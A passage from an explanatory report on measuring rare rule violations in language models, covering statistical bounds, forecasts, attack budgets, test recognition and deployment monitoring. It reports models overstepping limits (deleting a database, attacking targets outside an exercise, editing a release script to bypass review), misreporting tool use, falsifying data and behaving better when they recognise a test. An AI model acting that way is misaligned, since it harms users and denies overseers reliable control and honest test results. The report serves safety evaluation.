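Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average no matter how the software groups the partial answers, although poor grouping makes it less precise. The samples also remain useful if the tester later changes the definition of a violation, whereas a copy of the model altered to produce one kind of violation may rarely produce another. The method still needs access to the model's internal activity because the software uses it to group the partial answers.

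### Lower bounds that hold with certainty

All these methods give estimates that could be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound on the violation probability. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each step adds one token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the path. If the text at that point already breaks the rule, so does every continuation, and the software can add the probability of reaching that point to the lower bound.

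For example, if the software finds one violating branch with a probability of one in a million and a separate one with three in 10 million, the violation probability must be at least 1.3 in a million. Exploring more of the tree can only raise this lower bound. The search uses the model's internal activity to choose promising branches, and if it chooses poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

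One of the experiments asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb. At temperature 1, the lower bound on the probability of a violation was about four in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no violations and gave a range of zero to 5.2% for the probability. The budget was very small, though, since an upper limit of 5.2% corresponds to only about 69 sampled answers.

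A lower bound can show that a model fails a safety requirement but never that it passes. If the developer requires a violation probability below one in 10 million on this prompt, the bound proves that the model fails. If the requirement is one in a million, the bound doesn't show whether the model passes, because the unexplored branches may contain many more violations. To prove that it passes, the software would have to explore harmless answers until they made up at least 99.9999% of the total probability, which is impractical because a model can phrase a harmless answer in too many ways.

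The certainty also depends on the judge. In this experiment, the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. The experiment used the same list to judge Phi-4's answers to a prompt about an authorised person making an explosive for peaceful purposes, where it is debatable whether naming an ingredient breaks a rule. The bounds are therefore proven for how often the models name a listed chemical, not for how often they give usable help.

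### From one prompt to a whole deployment

A developer also needs to know what will happen when users send millions of different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use three measures. If n requests have violation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

- **Worst-query risk** is the largest of these probabilities.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of requests whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
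- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one violation when the model answers each request once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two hypothetical deployments of a million requests show why the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ so much:

| Requests | Worst-query risk | Expected violations | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a violation probability of one in a million | 0.0001% | 1 | 63% |
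| One request always produces a violation, and the others never do | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The expected number of violations is one in both cases, but in the first there is a 37% chance of none. Angell and colleagues mistakenly treat the chance of at least one violation in the first case as roughly 1, which is the expected number. By the rule of three, raising that chance to 95% would take about three million such requests.

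In the first deployment, there is no especially bad request for a tester to find or an operator to block. Jones and colleagues also found that the aggregate risk could be high even though no single request was likely to produce the harmful output.

### Extending a straight line

A small test will probably not include the worst request from a large deployment. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the test. They convert each violation probability p into a score:

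ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. The forecast assumes that, among the riskiest requests,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. For a deployment of n requests, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert the result back into a probability.

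In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies −ln p by a constant factor. Suppose one request in 100 has a violation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000:

| Share of requests | Violation probability at least | −ln p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
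| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |

−ln p falls by a third from the first row to the second, so the forecast reduces it by another third in each later row. A tester whose worst request so far had produced one violation in 10,000 answers would predict that the worst of 100,000 requests would produce about one violation in 60 answers.

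Small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If the measured probability in the second row were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 0.017 to 0.0027. An error of about threefold in the measurement becomes about sixfold in the forecast.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three known patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so its fit to a particular model and rule needs testing.

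### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% of them were too low. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

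The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average, even assuming that every forecast within a factor of ten was off by the full factor of ten. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 requests cut the average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average, for deployments of up to 500,000 requests.

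Most of these figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which a computer can calculate in a single step. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so this probability may be far below the true violation probability. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a keyword. The average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three.

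That result is encouraging, but the task was easier. The probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on this scale, and the deployments had no more than 10,000 requests. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the violation probabilities with importance sampling instead, which would avoid both the fixed sentence and most of the sampling.

Jones and colleagues also tested requests that were not meant to cause harm. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely the same model was to choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under each prompt. The average error for individual questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude. But a model's choice between two written options may poorly predict what it would do as an agent.

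### When the test leaves out a kind of request

All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real chatbot messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 messages based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

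They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance, since a different sample of requests would give a different line, and this usually makes the forecast too high. The second is curvature in the true relationship. If scores rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low, and if they rise more slowly, it will be too high. The third is a rare kind of request that appears in the deployment but not in the test, which always makes the forecast too low.

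The effect of chance may explain why about two-thirds of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were not too low. Their requests on each topic all came from one model following one set of instructions, so the test was unlikely to miss a whole kind of request. Real users' requests vary much more. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If it is impossible to tell from the common prompts how the model handles these attacks, a better formula for the line will not help.

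Angell and colleagues did not test for this problem in their own forecast. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and used it to predict the worst-query risk in the rest, the deployment set. The predictions were accurate, but each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the deployment set had another rewording in the test set. The method also does not extrapolate beyond the observed distribution, so it can never predict a violation probability higher than the highest one in the test set.

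Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In an experiment where the model was told never to reveal a password, training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But when they left out a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Becoming less safe can make a model easier to predict, just as a model that always breaks the rule can score well on consistency.

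### Estimates without access to the weights

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour using only prompts and answers. Their method, RareTrap, reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. A random process generates 1,000 prompts, and the model answers them.
2. The software keeps the tenth of the prompts with the most extreme answers.
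3. It makes small random changes to those prompts, and keeps a change only if the new answer is at least as extreme as the cut-off. This continues until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target.

Each round reaches answers about ten times rarer than the last. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, after which 33.5% of the answers reached the target. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers, and ordinary sampling of the same number would have found only about one that reached the target. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%.

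The experiments covered very long and repetitive answers, not rule-breaking. Length suits the method because an answer of 1,719 tokens is closer to the target than one of 878. For a rule against helping with crimes, nearly all the first 1,000 answers might be plain refusals, and a yes-or-no judge could not pick out the most extreme tenth. A tester would need a score that rises as an answer gets closer to breaking the rule.

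The results also depend heavily on the source of the prompts. RareTrap uses random numbers to pick 40 tokens from a second model's vocabulary, so the prompts are not a sample of what users write. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, produced highly repetitive answers to 5% of the prompts from one source and 0.09% from another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They checked four estimates against ordinary sampling and found close agreement, but make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

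### False alarms among rare violations

A judge's false alarms can outnumber rare violations in any test, and they add up when each request gets thousands of answers. If a judge wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000 and each request gets 10,000 answers, a model that never broke the rule would appear to break it at least once on 63% of requests.

False alarms probably do not explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B. The same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about two in 100,000 answers. At that rate, false alarms would account for no more than 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. But the rate could be higher for Llama if its refusals contain more wording that the judge misclassifies as help.

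Importance sampling can make false alarms much more damaging. In the earlier example, the original model gives a clean answer 99.99% of the time and the well-matched copy does so half the time. A clean answer therefore has an average weight of about 2, while a real violation has a weight of 0.0002, so wrongly flagging one clean answer counts for as much as 10,000 real violations. One such error in 1,000 samples would add 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true violation probability.

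These mistakes are easy to find because only a few flagged answers have enough weight to change the estimate much, and a person can read those first. This does not catch violations that the judge misses, which will be absent from both the estimate and the forecast.

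## Whether sampled tests capture the worst case

Every method so far, from counting violations to forecasting them, starts with a sample of contexts and answers. Developers and regulators also want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, a phrase with at least three meanings:

| Meaning | Example | What sampling can show |
|---|---|---|
| The worst answer to a fixed context | The most harmful reply a model might give to one particular request | An upper limit on how often the model breaks the rule there |
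| The worst context in a stated distribution | The riskiest of the million requests that users will send next month | An upper limit on the share of requests riskier than any tested |
| The worst context anyone could construct | A prompt that an attacker designs to make the model break the rule | No upper limit |

### What sampling can and cannot bound

At any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token some probability, so a model can in principle write any text, including the most harmful answer. Some software drops the least likely tokens, which rules out some of these texts. Estimating how probable a violation is is therefore more useful than asking whether one is possible. Sampling can provide this estimate for a fixed context, because the upper bound on the violation probability keeps falling as more clean answers are collected.

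A test that samples far fewer requests than a deployment receives will probably miss the riskiest one. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests from the same distribution as a deployment's million requests and knows the exact probability that the model will violate the rule on each one. Each of the 1,001,000 requests is equally likely to be the riskiest, so the chance that the riskiest is in the deployment is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a test 19 times as large as the deployment.

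By the rule of three, the tester can still be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of requests, or about 3,000 of the million, are riskier than the worst one tested. Sampling alone doesn't show how much riskier those requests are. The extreme-value forecasts in the previous section estimate that by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution.

For the worst context anyone could construct, more samples don't help. The argument has four steps:

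1. A test result depends only on how the model behaves in the tested contexts.
2. Take any model that passes the test, and imagine a second model that is identical except that it always breaks the rule when the context contains one particular 20-digit number.
3. Unless that number appears in the test, both models get the same result. If a billion test contexts each included one random 20-digit number, the chance of hitting the right one would be about one in 100 billion.
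4. No calculation from the test results can then distinguish the two models, although the second has a context with a violation probability of 1.

Testers cannot try every context, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different contexts of only 100 tokens. To rule out a context in which the model breaks the rule, they would need a proof about the model's internal computation or an assumption about how much behaviour can differ between similar contexts.

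### Whether unlikely contexts matter

When the concern is accidents, an operator has a good argument for ignoring contexts that nobody will ever send, because they can't hurt anyone. Rabanser and colleagues limit their reliability scores to natural variation and incidental faults and leave out adversarial attacks. An operator whose agent runs a nightly job on the company's own files can reasonably do the same.

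The argument is much weaker when someone else can choose the context. The misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues, for example, cover only attackers who don't adapt. A real attacker can read the model's reply and change the next request. Suppose a prompt that makes the model break a rule appears once in a trillion messages from ordinary users. If someone finds it and posts it online, thousands of people may send it the next day, and the old frequency no longer applies. An agent that reads web pages or email also takes in text from strangers, even if its user is honest.

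Unusual deployments can have the same effect without an attacker. A strange system prompt may appear in only one in a million of a developer's requests, but it appears in every request to the product that uses it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists other reasons why traffic changes, including new tools, world events and the seasons.

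So the operator's argument depends on who can write into the context and what they would gain from a violation. Attackers also have limited time and money, so it is useful to measure how often they succeed within a given number of attempts.

### Searching for violations

Testers can search directly for contexts in which the model breaks a rule instead of waiting for a random sample to include one. In red teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to cause a violation. A violation that can be reproduced proves that such a context exists, but if they find none, a better attacker still might.

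Kaur calculates how much evidence a failed attack provides. Suppose a red team's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to give equally strong evidence that a model's violation rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would break even the safe model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than the single failed campaign in the first example.

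These success rates are illustrative. A red team could measure its own rates only by attacking models already known to be safe or unsafe. Kaur also considers whether any method could produce a given harmful output. One reproducible violation nearly settles that question, but finding no violations is almost no evidence on it, however many trials are run.

### Attempt budgets

Researchers usually report the result of such a search as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that, despite its name, this is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attacker reached the goal, not the share of attacks that worked. The rate therefore depends on how many attempts each request gets.

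In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the researchers had sampled 392 answers to each request for the new method and chosen the one that looked most harmful, but had sampled only one answer for the older method. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a violation, 392 answers will include at least one violation 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

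Chouldechova and colleagues then tested two older Llama models on 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings. With one answer per request, the success rate was about 20% under nearly all settings. With 49 answers per request, the success rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the violation probability fell for many requests, but more requests moved from almost zero to a small probability. As with the hypothetical Models G and H, small probabilities on many requests produce more successes over many attempts than larger probabilities on a few.

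Repeating a request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. For one of the Llama models, asking up to 50 times at a high temperature produced at least one success on 83% of 160 requests. In an earlier study with about the same number of attempts, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Some of the requests were also poor tests of rule-breaking. Of ten meant to violate a policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless.

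Developers have begun to publish rates with their budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in content that an agent would read. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that Astra resisted these attacks better, but the 15-attempt figure could come from quite different patterns of vulnerability:

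| Pattern of vulnerability | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario is equally vulnerable | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
| 8.5% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

In OpenAI's own test of similar attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

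OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and reports the share of cases in which the model withstands all n attempts. This is pass^k measured under attack, so it cannot rise as n grows.

Even with a budget, a comparison can be unfair. OpenAI took its fixed set of attacks from programs instructed to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse than Astra. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to generate training data.

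Judges can also distort comparisons between systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge's errors undercount successes for one system and overcount them for the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

### When the model recognises a test

Sampling gives a valid bound only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. It may not if it can recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Test contexts may share features that real contexts lack, such as an exam-like question or an implausible story. If a model follows a rule only when it sees those features, even a million test answers that follow the rule don't show how it will behave in deployment. As with the hypothetical 20-digit number, the test misses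 the contexts where the model breaks the rule, but here those contexts are the ordinary ones.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They also had monitors check the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen.

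| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classification figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked. They don't show that it considered whether a task was a test while working on it, and the lower rates in the other columns suggest that it often didn't, or at least didn't write it down.

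Other measurements suggest that models' awareness of being tested has been rising. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which the rate of awareness rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Astra's rate at the maximum setting was 50.6%.

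The size of the effect on behaviour is less clear. Suppose a test finds a violation rate of r, and the model recognises a share a of the test runs. Even if it never breaks the rule in those runs, its violation rate in the others can be no higher than

r / (1 − a)

If a model breaks the rule in 0.2% of all runs and recognises the test in half of them, it breaks the rule in at most 0.4% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. If it silently recognises the test in 99% of runs, that rate could be as high as 20%. Test awareness that appears in the reasoning of half the runs is therefore a modest problem by itself, but unstated awareness could be a much larger one.

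*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that directly measured how telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In the experiment, peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. These findings, which peralice calls tentative, come from one task and one added sentence, picked as the most revealing prompt change from an earlier post. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work this out.

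In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on behaviour, although tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in internal activity that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because readers need such an estimate to adjust the test results.

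Developers and testers sometimes discount results because the model seemed to know it was being tested. Anthropic said it left out the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion about Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested, and the testing period was so short, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

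Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (exact confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%).

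Astra often reasoned about whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test would be weak evidence that it would attack real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that has learned to relax its rules in simulations can therefore cause real harm when it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

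### Tests built from real traffic

Testers can make a test harder to recognise, and more representative, by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
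3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a judge model to count the known kinds.
4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests.

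The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 violations per 100,000 answers would typically mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of the 13, little better than chance.

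The simulation had less of an advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Where behaviour had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change, so the simulation is still useful, mainly as a warning of large changes.

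The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software in the simulation and in ChatGPT. Without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

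Outside testers usually can't see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison of models, and anyone can repeat the test.

Even with good data, the simulation can miss violations that build up through the new model's own mistakes, because the new model writes only one answer and the earlier turns contain the old model's replies. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. According to OpenAI's summary, the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. For rare failures, developers still need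 adversarial searches and the methods in the previous section.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions affect files and other systems. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, using another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a safeguard allowed releases only from the reviewed version of the code, and Astra edited the release script to make an exception. The monitor gave neither model its highest-level flag, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such flags is about one in 18,000 on tasks like these.

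Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. To check whether this explained Astra's better result, OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks, so awareness visible in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. The check can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in the reasoning.

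### Incidents in deployed systems

Deployment shows how a model behaves when the consequences are real. In 2025, the Replit assistant deleted a production database, which its instructions forbade, and Operator made a purchase without confirmation. Testers have produced similar behaviour before release. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools.

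An incident like the Replit deletion shows that the probability of a violation was above zero in at least one real context, which refutes any claim that the agent always follows the rule. It doesn't give a rate, because the number of comparable sessions without an incident is usually unknown. One deletion in 10,000 sessions would be a rate of 0.01%, and one in 100 million would be 10,000 times lower. Even if the number of sessions were known, the exact confidence interval for the rate would be very wide after a single violation.

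The count of violations is also uncertain. People notice when an agent deletes a database, but they may never report one that reads a forbidden file and does nothing visible with it. Products with more users will have more incidents at the same violation rate, so counting news stories is a poor way to compare them. A single incident also doesn't show how likely the agent is to repeat it. The context may produce a violation almost every time, or the user may have made an ordinary request and received a one-in-a-million response.

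Testers can still use incidents to decide what to test. In 2026, earlier OpenAI models misbehaved severely while working on very hard hacking exercises, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then built a test in which the assigned exercise was extremely difficult and a forbidden shortcut through separate infrastructure was easier. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning, and Astra made none. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low.

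Developers who monitor their own systems know how many sessions had no incident, so they can publish incident rates. The figure of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, or about one in 2,800, comes from this kind of monitoring. It covers only some of ChatGPT's traffic, because Williams and colleagues included only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

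The figure also includes any mistakes by the judge model. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean answer in 10,000, false alarms would account for about 10 of the 35 cases. Rates also change after release. For the typical kind of misbehaviour in the study, the rate varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next, possibly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings.

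## How consistent a safety-relevant rule needs to be

A measured violation rate is hard to judge without a target. One case of calculator hacking in 2,800 answers is a nuisance, but a coding agent that deleted a database once in 2,800 tasks would be unusable. An operator can calculate a target from how often the model has the opportunity to break the rule, how much harm each violation does, how many violations other safeguards catch, and how much harm is tolerable.

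### Calculating a required level

Let N be the number of relevant uses in a year, meaning uses in which the model could break the rule. Let p be the average violation probability in those uses, c the share of violations that other safeguards catch in time, and h the harm from each one that gets through. The expected harm per year is N · p · (1 − c) · h. If the operator will tolerate harm of at most T per year, then

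p ≤ T / (N · h · (1 − c))

Take a formatting rule first. A company's software asks a model for JSON ten million times a day. Each malformed reply that reaches a customer costs 10 cents in support time, and the company will put up with $100 a day. A checking program catches 99% of malformed replies and asks the model again. Using daily figures,

p ≤ 100 / (10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01) = 0.01

The model can therefore break the rule in up to 1% of its replies. At that rate, it produces 100,000 malformed replies a day, and 1,000 of them reach customers. Without the checking program, the limit would be 0.01%. Either limit is easy to test. By the rule of three, about 300 samples with no violations support the 1% limit, and about 30,000 support the 0.01% limit.

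Now take a prohibition whose breach is irreversible. A coding agent handles 100,000 tasks a day in which it could delete a customer's only copy of a database, or 36.5 million a year. The operator will tolerate one such loss every ten years, so T is 0.1 losses a year and h is one loss. The answer depends heavily on the safeguards:

| Deletions that safeguards block | Highest tolerable violation probability | Clean tests needed to support it |
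|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion |
| 90% | 1 in 36.5 million | 110 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 365,000 | 1.1 million |

If the safeguards block 90% of violations, the operator would need to test the model on about as many tasks as the product handles in three years, without seeing a single violation. Improving the safeguards looks much easier than proving that the model is that reliable.

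The limit T is a value judgment, and how it is worded changes how low the violation probability must be. A limit of one loss per decade on average still leaves a 63% chance of at least one loss in any given decade. If the operator wants a 95% chance of no losses in a decade, the violation probability has to be about 20 times lower, or one in 710 million with the 90% safeguards.

A model that samples its answers almost always has a nonzero probability of violating a rule, so a developer who releases it accepts some risk, whether or not anyone has calculated it. This is true even for a harm as grave as a mass poisoning, though some people will understandably object to naming any tolerable amount of it.

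### One bad context, thousands of users

The formula gives the right average even when failures come in groups, as long as p and c are accurate. But grouped failures make p and c hard to estimate, and they can make the average a poor description of what happens.

Suppose someone publishes a workflow template for the coding agent, and 5,000 customers install it on the same day. Something in its wording makes the agent delete the database every time. If safeguards block 90% of the deletions, 500 customers lose their data. The operator was willing to accept that many losses in 5,000 years, so such a template could appear at most once in that time, even if the agent never failed in any other context. Tests that the operator ran before the template existed wouldn't have included it.

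The 90% figure is also doubtful here, because a filter given the same command 5,000 times will probably block it every time or never. The operator may do more good by limiting how far one context can spread, for instance by letting 50 customers use a new template for a week before offering it to the rest.

Adding a second safeguard helps less than multiplication suggests. If two safeguards each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why even separately built programs tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be:

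| Kind of violation | Share of violations | Each safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard to spot | 10% | 91% | 83% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

The pair misses 8.3% of violations instead of 1%, so the operator needs a violation probability about eight times lower than the simple calculation implies.

Human approval also has limits as a safeguard. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in an industrial control room will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts a failure rate as low as one in 100 only where the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. A person who approves an agent's actions all day may well do worse, because nearly all of those actions will be harmless.

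### What safety engineers require

Engineers have set numerical targets like these for decades. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) describes a cover that stops a rotating blade when someone lifts it. The cover needs to be more reliable if a failure could amputate a hand than if it could only bruise one, and if workers lift it many times a day rather than once a month.

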